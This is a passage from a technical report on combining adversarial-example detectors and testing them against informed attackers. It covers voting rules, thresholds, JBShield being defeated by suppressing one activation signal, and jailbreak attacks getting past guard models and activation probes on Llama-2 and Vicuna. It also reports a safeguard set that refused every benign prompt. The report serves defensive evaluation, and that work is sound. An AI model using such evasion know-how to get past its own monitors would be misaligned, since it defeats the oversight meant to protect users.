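| Both | 38.3% | 3.8% | 10.0 |
| DeepFool only | 19.7% | 12.2% | 1.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner only | 29.7% | 20.2% | 1.5 |
| Neither | 12.3% | 63.8% | 0.2 |

If τ is 5, the combined system raises an alarm only when both detectors do. This is the unanimous rule, which detects 38% of attacks with 3.8% false alarms. If τ is 1, the system raises an alarm when either detector does. This is the any rule, which detects 88% of attacks with 36% false alarms. If τ is between 1.5 and 1.6, the best rule is to follow the DeepFool detector and ignore the other one.

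The threshold τ can be set to minimize the expected harm from errors. If a share π of inputs are attacks and a missed attack is C times as harmful as a false alarm, this gives τ = (1 − π) / (Cπ). With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the unanimous rule is best when C is 500 (τ is about 2), and the any rule is best when C is 1,000 (τ is just under 1).

If all detectors are independent, have the same error rates and do better than chance, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of alarms. Counting votes is then the best way to combine them, and the threshold sets how many alarms to require. Specialised detectors usually break this condition, because one alarm can be stronger evidence than two others. Using three intrusion detectors on web traffic from Georgia Tech, Gu and colleagues found that an alarm from only PAYL, which looks for unusual byte frequencies, deserved more attention than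 simultaneous alarms from Snort and NetAD.

Dependence between detectors can produce odd rules. In another of their examples, it is twice as likely that both detectors stay silent during an attack as otherwise, so one of the best rules raises an alarm when both fire or both stay silent. The any rule is never best in that example. On a small sample, a result like this may be noise, and a cautious builder would allow only rules in which an extra alarm never makes an input look safer.

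The builder can compute the ratios from the joint table of alarms described earlier, but every pattern needs enough examples. A pattern that never occurs among the benign test inputs has an infinite ratio, so the builder should add a small count to every cell or use the independence formula for rare patterns.

This method also fails on attacks missing from its data. If the attacks in the example were all FGSM, the pattern "Carlini-Wagner only" would have a ratio of 0.09 / 0.20, or 0.44. An alarm from that detector alone would then count as evidence that the input was benign. With τ at 1, the rule would flag an input exactly when the DeepFool detector did, so it would catch 30% of Carlini-Wagner examples instead of the any rule's 80%.

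### Detectors trained without attacks

All of these options except the minimax weights depend on a list of known attacks, and even those weights usually combine detectors trained on such a list. A builder can avoid the list by training a detector only on benign activations and raising an alarm when an input's activations look unusual. Sperl acknowledges that an earlier detector by Ma and colleagues, which learns a boundary around normal activations, has this advantage.

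Ben Hmida and colleagues recently compared their detector with CIGA, a 2024 system that traces which units matter most to each benign prediction and learns what those traces normally look like.

| Attack | CIGA, trained on benign inputs | *NeuroTrace*, trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| PGD | 90.1% | 99.8% |
| APGD-DLR | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| SPSA | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| SIA | 95.6% | 98.3% |
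| Square | 94.2% | 98.6% |

CIGA detects at least 90% of each attack without training on any of them, and trails a detector trained on attacks by up to ten percentage points. The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. Both systems turn activations into graphs, which can be slow. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured 16 to 21 seconds to build the graph for one CIFAR-10 image, although they also quote 15 to 25 milliseconds for images processed in batches. At the slower speed, the method is better suited to investigations after the fact than to live traffic.

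A small amount of attack data may be enough to tune such a detector. The component of ENAD that draws a boundary around benign activations uses labelled attacks only to choose its settings and weight the layers. When FGSM was the only labelled attack, it reached an AUROC of 97.5 on Carlini-Wagner examples for DenseNet on house-number images, one point lower than when it was tuned on Carlini-Wagner examples. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC fell further, from 89.0 to 84.6.

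A detector trained only on benign inputs may raise alarms on harmless inputs whose activations are unlike those in its training data, such as grainy photographs or documents in an unfamiliar format. Adding such inputs to the training set reduces these false alarms, but it also widens the range of activations the detector treats as normal, which makes it easier for attacks to go undetected. An attack that keeps the activations within that range raises no alarm, however many benign examples the builder collects.

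The builder can also add such a detector to an existing set under the any rule, to catch attacks that no specialist detects. Like any other member, it then needs a share of the false-alarm limit, which requires a strict threshold. The builder has to check that it still catches unfamiliar attacks at that threshold, and can test this by leaving one known attack at a time out of the specialists' training.

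## Testing the set against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks aimed only at the guarded network. The evaluator now has to measure how often an attacker who knows the detectors can find an input that makes the network fail without triggering the combined alarm. The voting rule determines how many detectors the attacker must evade.

### What each rule demands of the attacker

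If the system requires k alarms from N detectors, an attack gets through when at least N − k + 1 detectors stay silent.

| Rule | Silent detectors needed, out of five | Silent detectors needed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 5 | 6 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Unanimous | 1 | 1 |

By this count, the any rule is by far the hardest to get past, although some detectors miss the attack before the attacker tries to silence them. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner example sets off only about two of the five kerasExC detectors on average, so under the any rule the attacker typically has to silence two detectors rather than five. Against five pure specialists, the attacker usually has to silence only one, and usually none if the attack uses a method that no specialist was built for.

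The unanimous rule's weakness has already appeared in a working detector. JBShield reads a language model's activations and flags a jailbreak only if two signals both exceed their thresholds, which amounts to a unanimous rule. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that suppressing one signal defeated the detector even while the other stayed active. Their attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, in settings where JBShield's designers had reported 0%. The weakness persisted when Derya and Sunar recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples, so it comes from requiring both signals, not from badly chosen thresholds.

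### Attacks on a single detector

Sperl and colleagues tested their design against an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the detector. They attacked one detector at a time, never a voting set. Sperl repeated the test in his thesis and got very different results. Distortion in the table is the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

| Guarded network | Source | Attacks that succeeded | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector |
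|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 2019 preprint | 99% | – | 62% higher |
| kerasExC (photographs) | 2019 preprint | 84.1% | 0.14 | 5.06 |
| LeNet (digits) | Thesis | 44.6% | 2.17 | 4.42 |
| kerasExM (digits) | Thesis | 97.6% | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| kerasExC (photographs) | Thesis | 53.3% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| ResNet (photographs) | Thesis | 99.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

In the preprint, the detector made the distortion in attacks on kerasExC 36 times as large, but in the thesis it only doubled it. The distortions differ even without a detector, so the two works must have used different networks or attack settings. The doubling is the better figure to plan around, because distortion grew by similar factors, between 1.8 and 2.9, on the other three networks in the thesis.

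Even a doubling is more than earlier detectors achieved. Sperl and colleagues compare their results with a 10% increase for related defences, which attackers bypassed every time. The detector makes attacks harder, but on two of the four networks in the thesis it stops almost none of them.

A longer search might have raised the 44.6% and 53.3% success rates. Carlini-Wagner, the attack in these tests, sets no limit on how far it may change an image, so a failure means only that the search ended before it found a solution. Sperl chose the search settings so that every attack on the unprotected networks succeeded, then used the same settings on the protected ones.

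For the thesis test, Sperl also replaced the two-output detector with one that gives a single score, and did not tune its threshold. The adaptive results don't include a false-alarm rate for this version, so a low attack success rate could mean that the detector is hard to fool or that it also flags many benign images.

Sperl argues that the successful attacks should not really count, because the changes are plainly visible to a human expert. In the original design, however, the expert examines an input only after an alarm, so nobody looks at the images the detector misses. Visibility is also a matter of judgement. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.85 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a typical change of about 4 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value, and 5.06 to about 23.

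### From one detector to five

The set is no harder to beat than its weakest detector under the unanimous rule. Under the any rule, it is at least as hard to beat as its strongest detector, and how much harder depends on whether a change that silences one detector also silences the others.

Suppose an attacker can get past each of five detectors 53.3% of the time, the figure the thesis reports for kerasExC. The table gives the share of attacks that would get past the whole set under three assumptions about how much the detectors' misses overlap.

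| Overlap between detectors | Any | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five independent | 4% | 56% | 98% |
| Four exact copies and one independent detector | 28% | 53% | 78% |
| Five exact copies | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The any rule cuts the attacker's success from 53% to 4% (0.533⁵) if the five detectors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if they are copies of one another. The kerasExC detectors for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool respond almost identically to ordinary attacks, so the middle row is a more plausible guess than the top one. On the ResNet, 99.7% of attacks beat the detector, so even five independent detectors of that strength would let 98.5% through.

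These figures are illustrations, and a real attacker could do better than any of them. Multiplying success rates treats the attacker's success against each detector as independent, but an informed attacker searches for one input that meets all the conditions at once.

Published evidence on combined detectors is discouraging. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues combined three weak image detectors under the any rule. The distortion an informed attacker needed rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, and inputs made to fool one detector often fooled the others.

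### Attacks on an assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their language-model safeguards both separately and as one system under the any rule. These safeguards are not divided by attack method. The guard model stopped nearly everything in the main attack, which left little to compare, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it.

The prediction from separate tests counted a harmful request as getting through only if it had succeeded against each of the six safeguards alone, which gave a success rate of 47%. When the combined system was attacked, 57% of the requests got through, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard. Combining the six therefore lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points relative to the best single safeguard, instead of the predicted 17.

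The same happened with Llama-2. Based on the separate tests, 1.3% of requests should have got past the six safeguards, but 6.3% did. The best single safeguard let through 5.3%, so combining the safeguards offered no improvement.

The pair of activation probes is the closest match to the detectors in this report. On Vicuna, 75% of requests got past both probes, 73% got past the better probe alone, and 74% succeeded with no safeguard. These differences are within the experiment's uncertainty, so two detectors that use the same network's activations gave no measurable protection against this attacker.

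A different threshold would not have fixed the middle-layer probe. Its threshold was −5.2, and the highest score among the 300 attacked prompts was −10.5. Catching even that one prompt would have required a much lower threshold, and at −5.2 the probe already blocked 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts. On unmodified prompts, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.933.

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain the gap between prediction and result by interactions between safeguards. Chance in the search is probably another large part of it. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against unprotected Vicuna, and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.62. From these figures, two runs would both succeed on

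0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of the requests, even with no safeguard present. The separate tests gave the same prediction, 67%, for the two probes. A request that fails in one search through bad luck looks protected, and each further safeguard adds another search that can fail this way. Combining separate results can therefore make a set look stronger than it is, even if its members don't interact.

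### When the attacker leaves the list

The guard model was the only safeguard that looked strong against the main attack, which used fluent prompts and got only 3% of requests past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack family, in which another language model rewrites the request. It got 19% of requests past the guard model, even though it tried about 24 prompts per request instead of 720.

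Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped 81% of these attempts. But 78% of the attempts failed even without it, so it lowered the success rate only from 22% to 19%. Its real effect may be somewhat larger, because searches against a safeguard got a head start by beginning with the final prompts from the unprotected run. Even so, an evaluator who tested only the main attack would have greatly overestimated this safeguard.

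This mistake is especially easy to make with a set that has one detector per known attack, because the builder trains on a list of methods and tends to test on the same list. An informed attacker can choose a method outside the list, or change a listed one until its detector no longer recognises it. The number of detectors is a poor measure of protection against such an attacker, because most of them were never trained on anything like the new input. The builder can add the successful attacks to the training data, but has to repeat the informed attack afterwards, since the attacker can adapt to the new detector too.

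Leaving one attack family out of training can reveal part of the problem before anyone attacks the set. In his thesis, Sperl trained a related detector, which uses the guarded network's gradients instead of its activations, on two of three families (PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and tested it on the third. He used three image collections and two networks for each. AUROC was at least 0.91 when he left out DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, but fell to between 0.45 and 0.66, close to guessing, when he left out PGD. An evaluator who held out only Carlini-Wagner would have concluded that the detector handles new attacks well.

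Results on ordinary attacks do not reliably predict which attacks will be hardest to detect once the attacker knows the detector. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the detector from Vashagh and Razavi-Far had AUROC scores of 98.9 for PGD, 99.6 for Carlini-Wagner and 99.9 for Flow. In a comparison where the attacks took the detector into account, the scores were 82.4, 78.6 and 76.9, so Flow went from the easiest of the three to detect to the hardest. The two tests followed different protocols, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop. Both tests also used single detectors, not a vote.

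### A test protocol

An evaluator can test a voting set as follows:

1. Fix the detectors, their thresholds and the voting rule. State what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change an input.
2. Attack the network and the complete set together, under the chosen rule. Count a success only if the network gives the wrong or forbidden output and the combined rule raises no alarm.
3. Run the same attack on the unprotected network, and on the network with each detector alone. Use the same inputs and comparable search effort throughout.
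4. Hold out one whole attack family from training, threshold setting and the choice of rule. Test on it with both ordinary and informed attacks, then repeat with each of the other families held out.
5. Increase the search effort until the success rate stops rising, and report the whole curve.
6. Repeat every search with several random seeds, the starting values for its random choices. Report each run as well as the average.
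7. Run the same set, at the same thresholds, on benign inputs from the intended use. Report the false-alarm rate beside every detection rate.

For combined image detectors, *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* separates attacks on the classifier and one detector from attacks on the classifier and all detectors at once, as in steps 2 and 3. Only the second kind directly tests the any rule. An input that evades every detector also gets past the majority and unanimous rules, so the attacker's success rate under the any rule is a minimum for the other two. Their rates can be higher because, for example, an attacker facing a majority vote of five detectors only has to evade three.

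For step 4, FGSM, BIM and PGD belong to one family, so the evaluator should hold them out together.

Averages over attack families can also hide a weakness that an attacker would exploit. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed the stricter score behind the minimax results, which counts an input as detected only if the detector catches every attacked version of it. If a set catches 90% of each of five attacks, this score can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on whether the misses fall on the same inputs. Trying several attacks requires no knowledge of the detectors, so this score supplements the informed attack but can't replace it.

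The thesis has an example of the curve in step 5. With a fixed limit on how much the image could change, PGD's success rate against the gradient-reading detector on one digit network levelled off at 66.8% after 1,000 search steps, and doubling the number of steps didn't raise it. That figure is more informative than a success rate from a single search length, although a different attack might still do better.

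Two runs with different seeds may be too few to set a baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the attack twice on unprotected Llama-2, and the two runs had a correlation of 0.50. No pair of safeguards exceeded that level, so the safeguards seemed to share no weaknesses beyond those of the model itself. After a third run, the average correlation between runs fell to 0.30, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded it. Three runs are a sensible minimum, and an evaluator needs more when attacks rarely succeed.

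If no attack succeeds, the evaluator should report the number of attempts and the search effort, not a success rate of zero. In 300 attempts, Alotaibi and Ahmed found no successful attack on Llama-2 with all seven safeguards. The attempts were 100 requests tried three times each, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent attempts, and a different attack family could succeed.

For language models, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed used another model as a grader, and it sometimes refused to judge a response. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. They sent the unresolved cases to a second grader and had a person check a sample. When the same grader judged a response twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, so a difference of one or two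 points between voting rules may come from the grading.

The Llama-2 result also shows why tests should report false alarms alongside detection. The assembled system let no attack through, which looks perfect on its own, but it also refused all 100 of the benchmark's benign prompts and all 400 from the other collection. Llama-2 without safeguards already refused 50% and 88% of them, respectively.
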